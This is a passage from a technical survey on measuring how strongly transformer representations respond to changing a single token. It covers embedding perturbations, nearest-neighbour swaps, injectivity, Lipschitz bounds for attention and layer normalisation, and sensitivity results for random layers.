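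Limiting the distance between embeddings is therefore a poor way to limit changes in meaning. The limit allows a swap that reverses a review's verdict and rules out any swap between words with orthogonal embeddings, even a harmless one.

In an untrained model, vectors Δ within the budget still exist, but none of them turns one token into another. The cosine between two random 768-dimensional vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations away. No pair in a vocabulary of 50,257 random embeddings would realistically come that close.

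A component shared by all the embeddings has the opposite effect. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared vector and an individual vector of the same length, all at right angles to one another. Every pair of tokens then has a cosine of exactly 0.5, and every swap is just within reach. A position vector has the same effect, because the model adds the same one to both candidates for a position. The share of the vocabulary within reach therefore depends on preprocessing, including whether the researcher subtracts the average embedding before rescaling.

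Upper bounds of the Lipschitz type extend easily to swaps outside the budget. If the output moves by at most L‖Δ‖₂ for every Δ, then replacing a token by another at cosine c satisfies

$$\frac{\|\varphi(X^i(\Delta)) - \varphi(X)\|_F}{\|\varphi(X)\|_F} \;\le\; \sqrt{2(1-c)}\;\cdot\;\frac{L\sqrt d}{\|\varphi(X)\|_F}.$$

The last fraction is the bound at the full budget. Multiplying it by 1.41 covers orthogonal tokens, and multiplying it by 2 covers the entire vocabulary. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound for random features relies on a Lipschitz argument, so it can be doubled in the same way. The doubled bound is still a constant over √n, which tends to zero as n grows, so the low sensitivity of random features extends to every real token.

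A sensitivity estimated by searching within the budget does not scale this way. If a search finds nothing above 0.1 at distances up to 27.7, the value at 39.2 could still be much higher, especially in an attention layer, where the softmax can respond abruptly once a score is large enough.

### The space between tokens

A continuous perturbation would be easier to interpret if the tokens lay on a smooth surface (a manifold), so that a short step from one token led towards others with related uses. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this idea on four models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension k, the count grows like r to the power k, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope k. A bend in the line means that the neighbourhood is not a manifold, or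 that it curves sharply.

At a significance level of 0.001, the test rejected the manifold hypothesis for 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise. GPT-2 violated it at 12 tokens for small r and at 7 for larger r, and Pythia did not violate it at any token.

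These counts amount to about one token in a thousand, but they do not estimate how many neighbourhoods are irregular. The three researchers emphasise that failing to reject the hypothesis gives no evidence that it is true. The test also requires a judgement about how far from each token the theory should hold, which they made by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

Even among tokens that passed, the estimated dimension of the neighbourhood varied widely. In GPT-2, the estimate at small distances was below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter. A fixed perturbation budget can therefore reach many alternatives from one token and hardly any from another.

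Robinson and colleagues conclude that a prompt containing an irregular token will probably produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. They support this with a theorem about when irregularities persist into a model's output, but leave measuring the responses to later work. Their results also count against treating every point between two tokens as a blend of the two meanings.

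Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much shorter steps in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in succession, partly on perturbed embeddings, then checked whether the perturbed vectors still corresponded to the original text. For each input, they took one gradient step that increased the model's loss, keeping the total length of the perturbation over all tokens to at most 0.1, and matched each perturbed vector to the vocabulary token with the highest cosine similarity.

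In all six tasks, the recovered text was identical to the original. The original token's cosine similarity exceeded that of the best alternative by at least 0.07. The average shift of a single token was between 0.0013 and 0.0075.

A model can still be highly sensitive to perturbations that no one could make by typing. In a separate robustness test, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the tasks one after another, without their method, averaged 53.2 points on ordinary inputs and 32.3 under perturbed embeddings. With their full method, the scores were 56.1 and 42.1. The score combines accuracy on classification tasks with a measure of word overlap on writing tasks.

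The perfect recovery does not carry over to word sensitivity, which allows much larger perturbations. If two tokens of length √d have cosine similarity c, their midpoint is ½√(2d(1 − c)) from each of them, which is never more than the budget of √d. At d = 768, the midpoint between orthogonal tokens is 19.6 away, and the budget is 27.7. A perturbation that uses the full budget can therefore cross the midpoint to any token that is not exactly opposite, and nearest-neighbour matching would then no longer return the original. A perturbation this large may also move the row outside the region where tokens lie. For example, Δ = x_i doubles the row's length to 2√d, but all tokens are rescaled to length √d.

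### Nearest neighbours as a stand-in for a tiny step

When a company offers a model only through an interface that accepts text, a tester cannot perturb its embeddings at all. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, start from a continuous definition and then replace the continuous step with a swap. They define the sensitivity of the model at token t_i as

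$$\lim_{\|\delta t_i\| \to 0} \frac{\omega\big(\mathcal{S}(x),\, \mathcal{S}(x_{[t_i \leftarrow t_i + \delta t_i]})\big)}{\|\delta t_i\|},$$

where 𝒮(x) is here the probability distribution over the model's responses to the prompt x, and ω is a distance between two such distributions. The limit requires ever smaller changes to t_i, which text does not allow. In its place they swap t_i for each of its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

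They compare distributions because a language model usually samples its text at random, so two responses to the same prompt may differ by chance. The tester samples several responses to the original prompt and several to each altered prompt, converts the responses to vectors, and measures how similar they are. If the responses to an altered prompt differ from the original responses more than the original responses differ from each other, the token has an effect. The method gives the size of the effect and a p-value. In one of their examples, the responses to a request for legal advice depended on a person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

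This test is practical, but it doesn't measure the limit in the definition. The nearest neighbour can be far away. At a cosine of 0.639, for example, the distance is 85% of the length of the token's own embedding. Substituting a neighbour can also reverse the meaning. In the embeddings from Miyato and colleagues' ordinary film-review classifier, the three nearest neighbours of "good" include "bad", so the test would average the effect of "bad" with those of "great" and "decent".

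Rauba and colleagues score tokens by the average difference between responses, without the division by step length in the definition. A token with distant neighbours may therefore score high because its replacements are less similar to it. The tester has no access to the model's internals, so the neighbours must also come from another embedding, and they may not be neighbours in the model under test. Conti and colleagues avoided this last problem by taking neighbours from the BERT model they were studying.

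### Distinct prompts, distinct representations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts made of real tokens almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. Their theorem covers transformers with causal masking, a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. It requires that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

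The proof fixes two prompts s and s′ and treats the distance between their last vectors as a function of the weights θ:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|_2^2.$$

The network's components are smooth enough to make h real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If the first difference comes earlier, one attention head can direct nearly all of the last position's attention to it.

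Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation. Because there are only finitely many prompts, the probability that at least one pair shares a representation is also zero. Gradient descent preserves this result because its steps can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

The theorem applies only to prompts made of real tokens. If arbitrary vectors are allowed, components of the network can merge inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double. Even with real tokens, swapping one for another with exactly the same embedding changes nothing, and rounding the vectors to a few bits can give different prompts the same representation. Activation functions that are not smooth can also do this, so the theorem does not cover ReLU.

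Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for different prompts with the same last vector. They compared 100,000 prompts, in about 5 billion pairs, and found no distance below 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. These are absolute distances, so part of the increase may come from the vectors themselves getting longer.

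A second experiment comes closer to measuring single-token sensitivity. The researchers chose the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and compared the results. For Gemma 3-1B this produced 343 billion pairs, about the number you get by pairing all 262,000 continuations of each prompt with one another. Such pairs differ only in their final token. Again, no two vectors coincided. But changing the final token directly affects the vector at that position, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far changing an early word in a long prompt can move that vector.

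Injectivity guarantees that different texts have different representations, but not that those representations are far apart. The identity map, for example, is injective but has low word sensitivity. Word sensitivity measures the effect of the most influential change, while injectivity depends on the least influential one. A network could separate every pair of prompts by a tiny distance and have almost no word sensitivity, or respond strongly to most words and still give one pair of synonyms the same representation.

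Late in 2025, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tried to measure the missing distances. One of his measures is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the last vectors of any two prompts. An error of less than half the margin in each vector cannot make two prompts coincide. The other is the co-Lipschitz constant, which divides the distance by the number of positions at which the prompts differ and takes the smallest ratio:

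$$\alpha = \min_{s \neq s'} \frac{\|F(s) - F(s')\|_2}{\#\{t : s_t \neq s'_t\}}.$$

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a representation can move. The co-Lipschitz constant gives the least that it must move for each changed token.

He estimated both on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, using prompts of 16 to 512 tokens from film reviews and web text. He used the lowest 1% of values instead of the minimum to reduce the influence of outliers, and divided by the average vector length in each layer. The rescaled margin was fairly stable across prompt lengths, while the co-Lipschitz estimate fell as prompts grew longer. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the rescaled margin stayed near 0.2 and the co-Lipschitz estimate near 0.002, with no systematic drift during training.

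Von Strauss suggests that longer contexts dampen the effect of a fixed number of token edits. His data do not establish this, because he sampled pairs of unrelated prompts rather than pairs that differ in one token. Two unrelated 512-token texts differ at nearly every position. If their rescaled distance is 1, the ratio of distance to differing tokens is about 1/512, compared with about 1/16 for 16-token texts at the same distance. The estimate would therefore fall with length even if the effect of a single edit stayed the same.

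His rounding experiment is more conclusive. Rounding the last vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per coordinate produced no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Prompts whose vectors differ in exact arithmetic can therefore have identical vectors at the precision of a coarsely compressed model.

### Which perturbation to use

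An arbitrary vector is the right choice for an upper bound, for comparing architectures with random weights, and for any calculation that needs a derivative. The budget should be reported as a fraction of the length of the token's vector, along with how many tokens share it, because a total of 0.1 spread over a whole input is a very different test from a shift of √d in one token.

A nearest-neighbour swap suits questions about the smallest change possible in real text, and it works when the embeddings are inaccessible. Each result should include the cosine similarity between the two tokens, since some neighbours are closer than others. Someone also has to read the list of neighbours and separate the synonyms from the antonyms.

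Natural edits, such as a typo, a synonym or an added "not", are suited to testing how a model treats its users' writing. The tester chooses them by meaning and ignores embedding distance. If an edit changes the number of tokens, the word-sensitivity ratio no longer applies directly, because X and its altered version have different numbers of rows. The tester can instead compare a single vector for each text, such as the one at the last position.

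When a search over vectors produces a high value, real tokens are worth testing at the same position. Trying every possible replacement in GPT-2 takes 50,256 runs. If the token with the largest effect moves the representation far less than the vector did, the high value is not evidence that the model responds strongly to real tokens.

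## Computing the sensitivity: estimates and bounds

No formula gives the word sensitivity of a real network, because it is a maximum over every position and every vector Δ within the budget. The largest ratio found by a search is a lower bound, and a proof can give an upper bound. The Jacobian gives the effect of a very small change, which takes little compute to find but can be above or below the true value.

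### Searching with gradient ascent

The denominator ‖φ(X)‖ does not depend on Δ, so a search only has to maximise the distance in the numerator. The standard method is gradient ascent with a projection that keeps Δ within the budget:

1. Run the model on the original text and store φ(X).
2. Choose a position i and a random Δ of length at most √d.
3. Compute the squared distance ‖φ(Xⁱ(Δ)) − φ(X)‖² and its gradient with respect to Δ.
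4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to Δ.
5. If Δ is now longer than √d, multiply it by √d/‖Δ‖.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the distance stops growing.
7. Start again from other random vectors and at other positions. Keep the largest distance and divide it by ‖φ(X)‖.

The search needs a random start because the squared distance has its minimum at Δ = 0, where the gradient is zero. With 100 positions, ten starts per position and 100 steps per start, the search takes 100,000 forward and backward passes, far fewer than the 5 million runs needed to try every real replacement in GPT-2.

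The search gives a lower bound on the supremum because it tries only permitted vectors, and the supremum is at least as large as the ratio at any of them. For the same reason, the estimate for a text should be the maximum over restarts, not the average. Bombari and Mondelli used constrained gradient ascent for their random layers and plotted averages over ten independent trials, which describe a typical case.

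Attention gives a simple example of a poor local maximum. Suppose one token attends equally to 100 tokens, and Δ changes its score for one of them. Raising that score far enough increases the weight from 0.01 to almost 1, while lowering it can only reduce the weight to 0. If the random start lowers the score, gradient ascent keeps lowering it, because that also increases the distance, and the search ends with a change of 0.01 instead of 0.99. A second start from −Δ would find the larger change.

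Castin and colleagues met this difficulty in a harder search, for whole inputs that maximize the local Lipschitz constant of an attention layer. Gradient ascent gave poor results because the objective has many local maxima, so they constructed the inputs by hand.

A search for a Lipschitz constant also divides the output change by the length of the perturbation, which favors small perturbations. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) describes adversarial search as common practice for estimating this constant. It applied projected gradient ascent to a model that produces its answer by following a learned velocity. The largest ratio was 580, although every velocity in the experiment had a norm below 10. Two such velocities differ by less than 20, so a ratio of 580 requires an input change below about 0.034. Word sensitivity does not divide by the input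 change, and reaching its maximum often takes most of the perturbation budget.

### Singular vectors and random noise

For attention there is a cheaper candidate for Δ. When Δ shifts one token, another token j's score for it changes by

$$\frac{x_j^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,\Delta}{\sqrt{d'}}.$$

Of all vectors of length √d, the matrix W_Q^⊤W_K stretches Δ = √d·v the most, where v is its unit-length leading right singular vector. For BERT-Base, Bombari and Mondelli found this vector for each head in the first layer, averaged the vectors and rescaled the average.

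This method needs no optimisation, but it has several weaknesses. It ignores the text, so the stretched vector may be almost at right angles to the tokens whose attention it should attract. A singular vector also has no fixed sign, and v attracts attention from the tokens that −v repels, so both are worth trying. If two heads have similar vectors with opposite signs, averaging them cancels the direction they share. Finally, the vector that most changes the first layer's scores may not be the one that most changes the twelfth layer's output.

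The first weakness is serious in a layer with random weights. In Bombari and Mondelli's random attention layer, the largest singular value is about 2, and the vector it stretches most points in a direction unrelated to the text. A typical score then changes by about 2, while the most effective vector for any one token changes that token's score by about 28 at d = 768. The leading right singular vector of XW_Q^⊤W_K takes the text into account because it maximises the sum of the squared score changes over all tokens. For 100 orthogonal tokens, using this vector raises the typical change in the random layer to about 3.8.

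Random Gaussian noise of the same length as Δ serves as a baseline. In the random attention layer, it changes a typical score by about 1. Bombari and Mondelli ran this comparison on BERT-Base to check that the direction of their perturbation mattered and not only its length. A singular vector or a noise sample is only one of the permitted vectors, so the ratio it gives is a lower bound on word sensitivity. Noise usually gives a very weak bound, so a small response to it isn't evidence of low word sensitivity.

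### The power method and the local value

The local Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian J, which for an attention layer has nd rows and nd columns. With n = 100 and d = 768 it has 5.9 billion entries, or about 24 gigabytes at four bytes each. The power method finds its norm without ever forming the matrix:

1. Draw a random n × d matrix U and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute JU with a Jacobian-vector product, which carries the derivative in the direction U forward through the network.
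3. Compute J^⊤(JU) with a vector-Jacobian product, the operation that backpropagation performs.
4. Record ‖JU‖², scale the result of step 3 to length 1 and use it as the new U.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the recorded number settles, then take its square root.

Each round multiplies every component of U by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. If the second-largest singular value is 90% of the largest, the ratio of the second component to the leading one is multiplied by 0.81 each round and falls by a factor of about 70 in 20 rounds. Stopping early gives a figure that is too low. It is also easy to forget the square root. Castin and colleagues explain in their main text that the method converges to the squared norm, but the formula in their appendix omits the square.

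The method also works for whole networks. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) used it in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* to compute the Jacobian norm of an image classifier, excluding its first embedding layer, at every image in a test set.

The same method measures sensitivity to token i alone if the starting U is zero outside row i and every other row is reset to zero after step 3. It then returns the spectral norm of J_i, the d columns of the Jacobian that belong to that token. Multiplying this norm by √d/‖φ(X)‖ and taking the largest value over positions gives the linear approximation to word sensitivity.

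The norm for all tokens, ‖J‖, can be up to √n times the largest norm for one token, ‖J_i‖. For example, an attention layer can write the average of the n tokens to each of the n output rows. Shifting every token by the same vector then shifts every output row by that vector, so ‖J‖ = 1. Shifting one token by Δ shifts each row by Δ/n, so ‖J_i‖ = 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 tokens.

For a single attention head, Castin and colleagues give the Jacobian explicitly. Let A = W_K^⊤W_Q/√d′ and V = W_V, and let x̄_i be the average of the tokens, weighted by row i of P. If a small vector ε shifts only token m, output row i changes by

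$$V\Big[\underbrace{P_{im}(x_m-\bar x_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top\varepsilon}_{\text{new key}}+\underbrace{P_{im}\,\varepsilon}_{\text{new value}}+\underbrace{\mathbf 1_{i=m}\sum_j P_{mj}(x_j-\bar x_m)\,x_j^\top A\,\varepsilon}_{\text{new query}}\Big].$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when i = m and 0 otherwise, because the new query affects only the changed token's own row. In every other row, both remaining terms contain P_im, the attention weight from token i to token m before the change. If no other token attends to m, a small change to m has almost no effect on the other tokens' outputs.

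When no token is longer than R, the formula also gives an upper bound on the one-token norm:

$$\|J_m\| \le \|V\|\Big[(1+2\|A\|R^2)\Big(\sum_i P_{im}^2\Big)^{1/2}+\|A\|R^2\Big].$$

Here and below, the norms of J_m, V and A are spectral norms. With ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 1 and equal attention over 100 tokens, the bound is 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.3. This bound holds only at the original text. If a finite Δ draws attention to token m, the sum in the middle increases as Δ grows.

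### Why attention needs a bounded input

An upper bound for finite changes must cover every point between the original token and the changed one. Kim and colleagues proved that no bound on the Jacobian of attention holds for all inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the layer computes softmax(aXX^⊤)X for a constant a.

Suppose token i is zero. Its score for every token is then zero, so it attends equally to all n tokens, and its output is their average. The derivative of that output with respect to x_i is

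$$J_{ii} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\frac1n.$$

For the three tokens 0, 10 and −10 with a = 1, the variance is 66.7 and the derivative is 67. For 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is 6,667. A slight increase in x_i shifts its attention from one extreme token to the other, and the further apart they are, the faster its output changes. The variance has no upper limit, so the derivative has none either. The proof changes only one token, so it applies directly to single-token sensitivity.

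Rescaling every token to length √d ensures that no token in the original text is at zero, but the perturbation Δ = −x_i moves token i to zero. The other tokens still have length √d, so the derivative at that point is finite, though it may be large.

Kim and colleagues also proposed an attention layer that has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs of a given length. It computes scores from the squared distance between a query and a key instead of their inner product, and uses the same weight matrix for queries and keys. The standard layer has a finite constant only if the size of the inputs is limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a minor restriction in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. For arbitrary vectors Δ, the perturbation budget limits the size of the inputs.

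### Bounds on a ball

Castin and colleagues considered inputs in which no token is longer than R. In their Theorem 3.3, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head on this set is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}.$$

The bound grows like √n. For ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 1 and n = 100, it equals √3 × √(401 + 100), or about 38.8.

The proof of Theorem 3.3 ends with n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1, so it supports a smaller bound, 24.6 for the same example. The same paper's bound for causally masked attention also has n + 1. Yudin and colleagues derived ‖V‖√n(1 + 2‖A‖R²) as an improvement on Theorem 3.3. Their bound gives 30 for this example, which is tighter than the theorem as stated but looser than the 24.6 from its proof.

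Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the length of the text, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^{2‖A‖R²}. It is useful only when ‖A‖R² is small, as the values for ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 100 show:

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | ‖A‖R² = 1 | ‖A‖R² = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, Theorem 3.3 | 38.8 | 3,470 |
| The same, as proved (n + 1) | 24.6 | 1,740 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 30 | 2,010 |
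| Castin and colleagues, independent of length | 29.6 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

The second column is closer to practice. Castin and colleagues estimated a related quantity, which uses an eigenvalue of A instead of its norm, at between 100 and 1,000 for pretrained BERT and GPT-2. The norm is at least as large as the eigenvalue, so ‖A‖R² is at least as large as the quantity they estimated.

To turn a Lipschitz bound L into a bound on word sensitivity, multiply it by the largest permitted perturbation and divide by the length of the output:

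$$\mathcal S_\varphi(X)\le\frac{L\sqrt d}{\|\varphi(X)\|_F}.$$

The ball must contain the perturbed token, whose norm can be up to 2√d. If ‖A‖R² = 1 for the original tokens with R = √d, then ‖A‖R² = 4 with R = 2√d, and the bound from Theorem 3.3 rises from 38.8 to about 140.

An upper bound on sensitivity requires a lower bound on the denominator, ‖φ(X)‖. For one text, a single run of the model gives the denominator's exact value. A bound for all texts requires a proof that ‖φ(X)‖ stays above some level, but attention outputs can have a small norm when the tokens' contributions cancel. Bombari and Mondelli prove only that the norm of the attention output is at most √(nd). This helps to show that sensitivity is high, which was their aim, but cannot show that it is low.

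Even with the longest possible output, √(nd), the converted bound is 140/√100 = 14. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound of 3 for an output of this length. Each row of the attention output is V times a weighted average of tokens, so with ‖V‖ = 1 its length is at most √d before the change and at most 2√d after it. No row can therefore move by more than 3√d, which limits the ratio to 3. In this example, the Lipschitz bound is tighter only for perturbations shorter than about a third of the budget.

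### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds in the table depend only on the size of the weights and tokens. Yudin and colleagues obtained a local bound that also uses the attention pattern:

$$\|J\|\le\|V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big\|\Big),$$

where every norm is a spectral norm and p_i is row i of P. The last matrix is the Jacobian of the softmax. Its norm is at most 1/2, falls to 1/n when attention is uniform over n tokens, and approaches zero when one token receives all the attention.

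In principle, this bound can grow faster with n than that of Castin and colleagues. In tests of a vision transformer on 5,000 images, with 196 tokens per image, it was tighter than the earlier bounds. Yudin and colleagues estimate the last norm from the two largest weights in the row instead of computing it exactly. Their estimate exceeded the true value by 3.5% on average. These tests did not include language models.

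The simplest upper bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues explain that the factor for a residual connection is 1 plus the constant of the layer inside it. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, calls the product significantly loose.

Layer normalisation makes the problem much worse. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) bounds its Lipschitz constant by the largest learned scale divided by √ε, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With a scale of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is 316. Even if every attention and fully connected layer had a constant of 1, each residual block would contribute a factor of 1 + 316 = 317, and the 24 blocks of a twelve-layer model would give a bound of about 10⁶⁰. Layer normalisation is this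 sensitive only when the coordinates of its input vector are almost identical, which ordinary text is unlikely to produce, but the product assumes this worst case at every block.

### How the local constant grows with text length

Castin and colleagues applied the power method to attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, using extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten extracts, ran the model and recorded the vectors entering the layer. The local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) with text length n in BERT, with and without causal masking, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. At that rate, quadrupling the length multiplies the constant by 1.4, whereas √n growth would double it.

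To test whether the √n in their bound was necessary, they constructed inputs with one token at one point and n − 1 identical tokens at another. The two points lie along an eigenvector of A, chosen so that all the identical tokens attend to the lone one. Moving the lone token then moves n − 1 output rows by the same amount, which gives a factor of about √(n − 1) when V is the identity. The constants measured on these inputs grew like √n. In the randomly initialised GPT-2, this growth rate required token vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text. Growth was slower with shorter vectors.

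This worst case requires changing only one token. It also has high word sensitivity because nearly every output row is a copy of the lone token. Shifting that token by a small Δ therefore changes the output by about ‖Δ‖/R of its norm, regardless of the number of tokens.

Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, as its local constant could grow faster than √n on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to its learned position vectors, which make the size of the tokens entering the layer depend on the length of the text. The faster growth is consistent with the theorem, which gives √n growth only for a fixed R.

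These measurements allow all tokens to change and do not divide by the norm of the output, ‖φ(X)‖. If each output row keeps a roughly constant norm as the number of tokens n increases, ‖φ(X)‖ grows like √n. So even if the local Lipschitz constant grows like n^(1/4), the relative effect of a small change to one token falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

### The exact sensitivity of the softmax

Emadi found an exact formula for how far attention weights can move when the scores change slightly. Let p be the weights in one row, and let p(S) be the total weight of a set S of tokens. If no score changes by more than a small amount s, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most θ(p)·s, where

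$$\theta(p)=4\max_S\,p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big).$$

Raising the score of every token in S by s and lowering all the others by s reaches the maximum. The factor θ is 1 when some set of tokens holds exactly half the weight, and 0 when a single token holds all of it. This is consistent with the softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* proves that the constant is the same for every ℓ_p norm, but only when scores and weights are measured in the same norm, whereas Emadi measures scores by the largest change and weights by the total change.

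Concentrated attention can still be highly sensitive. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are less even than four weights of 0.25, but θ is 1 in both cases because each set can be split into two pairs that each sum to 0.5. The size of the largest weight guarantees that θ is below 1 only if that weight is more than 0.5. If it is 0.9, θ is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

Emadi measured this during the first 2,000 training updates of three GPT-2-style models, each with 774 million parameters and normalisation before each layer. The average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer sampled. A minority of rows became much less sensitive. In the middle layer, the fifth percentile of the estimates fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run. The estimates are lower bounds because finding the best set S is too slow for long rows. The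 runs stopped early in training, so they do not show what happens in a finished model.

An attention row can have high softmax sensitivity θ and still respond weakly to a change in one other token. θ applies directly only to the changed token's own row, where the new query can change every score. In any other row, only the score for the changed token changes. If that token has attention weight q, a small score change s changes the row's weights by a total of about 2q(1 − q)s. With uniform attention over 100 tokens, this is about 0.02s, although θ is 1.

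All these formulas describe small changes, so they share the Jacobian's weakness when the softmax is saturated, meaning one token has nearly all the weight. Suppose four tokens have scores of 20, 0, 0 and 0. The first token's weight is 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁹, and θ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the weights appear fixed. If a perturbation lowers the first score by 25, which the budget allows in Bombari and Mondelli's random attention layer, that token's weight falls to 0.002.

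A low local sensitivity value is weak evidence of low word sensitivity. One can check this by applying a finite perturbation of the intended length and running the model again.

### Errors and their direction

Most mistakes in a measurement push the result in a predictable direction:

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local maximum | Too low | More starts, including −Δ for each Δ |
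| Saturated softmax | Usually too low | Start from vectors of full length |
| Low numerical precision | Too low or too high | Repeat in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic |
| Tiny denominator | Very high even for a small movement | Report numerator and denominator separately |
| Replacement that changes the number of tokens | Usually too high | Count the tokens before and after |
| Dropout left on | Usually too high | Run the same text twice |

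Saturation affects gradient ascent as well as the local value. Where the attention weights barely respond to Δ, the gradient that reaches Δ through them is almost zero and the search stalls. Starting from long vectors Δ helps because some of them may already have shifted attention to other tokens.

Numerical precision matters most for small perturbations. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, represents numbers in steps of 0.4% to 0.8% of their size. If a perturbation changes a coordinate by 0.1%, rounding either removes the change or turns it into a full step. Dividing a small output change by a small input change to estimate a derivative magnifies this error. The Jacobian-vector products in the power method avoid that division, though they still benefit from higher precision.

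Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, adds differences unrelated to Δ. Emadi disabled it before measuring attention.

A replacement that changes the number of tokens can be hard to notice, because software that cuts or pads every text to a fixed length still returns a number. Suppose a typo splits the second token of a 100-token text in two, and the software drops the last token to keep the length at 100. Every row from the second onwards now holds a different token. For the identity map with orthogonal tokens, the ratio is 1.41, ten times the 0.141 for replacing one token with another. Nearly all of that difference comes from comparing each token with its neighbour.

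## Untrained networks: when one word registers

A search can only estimate word sensitivity, but Bombari and Mondelli proved how it behaves in layers with random weights. As texts get longer, the effect of one token shrinks toward zero in a random fully connected layer but persists in a random attention layer. For a given text whose embeddings all have length √d, each result holds with a probability, over the random draw of weights, that approaches 1 as d grows.

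### Fully connected layers

In the random features map, φ(X) = ρ(V flat(X)), the entries of V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/(nd). Since flat(X) has length √(nd), each of the k neurons receives a weighted sum with variance 1. Theorem 1 assumes that the non-linearity ρ has a finite Lipschitz constant M and is not zero everywhere, and that k is at least proportional to nd. The proof then takes three lines:

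$$\begin{aligned}
\|\varphi(X^i(\Delta))-\varphi(X)\|_2 &\le M\,\|V\|\,\|\Delta\|_2 \le C\sqrt{k/n},\\
\|\varphi(X)\|_2 &\ge c\,\sqrt{k},\\
\mathcal S_\varphi(X) &\le \frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the spectral norm ‖V‖ is at most a constant times √(k/(nd)) and Δ has length at most √d. The second holds because the squared length of φ(X) is a sum of k independent terms, so it stays close to its mean, which is proportional to k. Dividing the first line by the second gives the third. The bound on ‖V‖ does not depend on i or Δ, so it covers every position and every permitted perturbation at once.

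For the ReLU with k = nd, the norm ‖V‖ is about 2, and φ(X) has length about √(k/2) because the ReLU sets half of the sums to zero. Word sensitivity is therefore at most 2√2/√n, which is 0.28 for 100 tokens and 0.14 for 400. The identity map's sensitivity also falls as 1/√n, so a random fully connected layer does little more than preserve each token's share of the input.

The layer needs many neurons for this to hold. A Δ parallel to one neuron's weights for the changed token shifts that neuron's sum by about √(d/n), or 2.8 for d = 768 and n = 100, while the sum typically has size 1. No single Δ can be parallel to the weights of thousands of neurons. About d neurons are enough, fewer than the theorem requires, because Δ is multiplied by only the d columns of V that belong to its token. With only those columns, the ReLU bound becomes √2(1 + √(d/k))/√n. At n = 100 it is 0.28 for k = d and 0.16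 for k = nd.

Bombari and Mondelli checked the theorem on BERT-Base embeddings of IMDb film reviews. They kept the first n tokens of each review and the first d coordinates of each embedding, with d set to 192, 384 or 768. The estimated sensitivity fell as n increased, and the curves for the three values of d practically coincided, as expected from a bound that depends on n but not on d.

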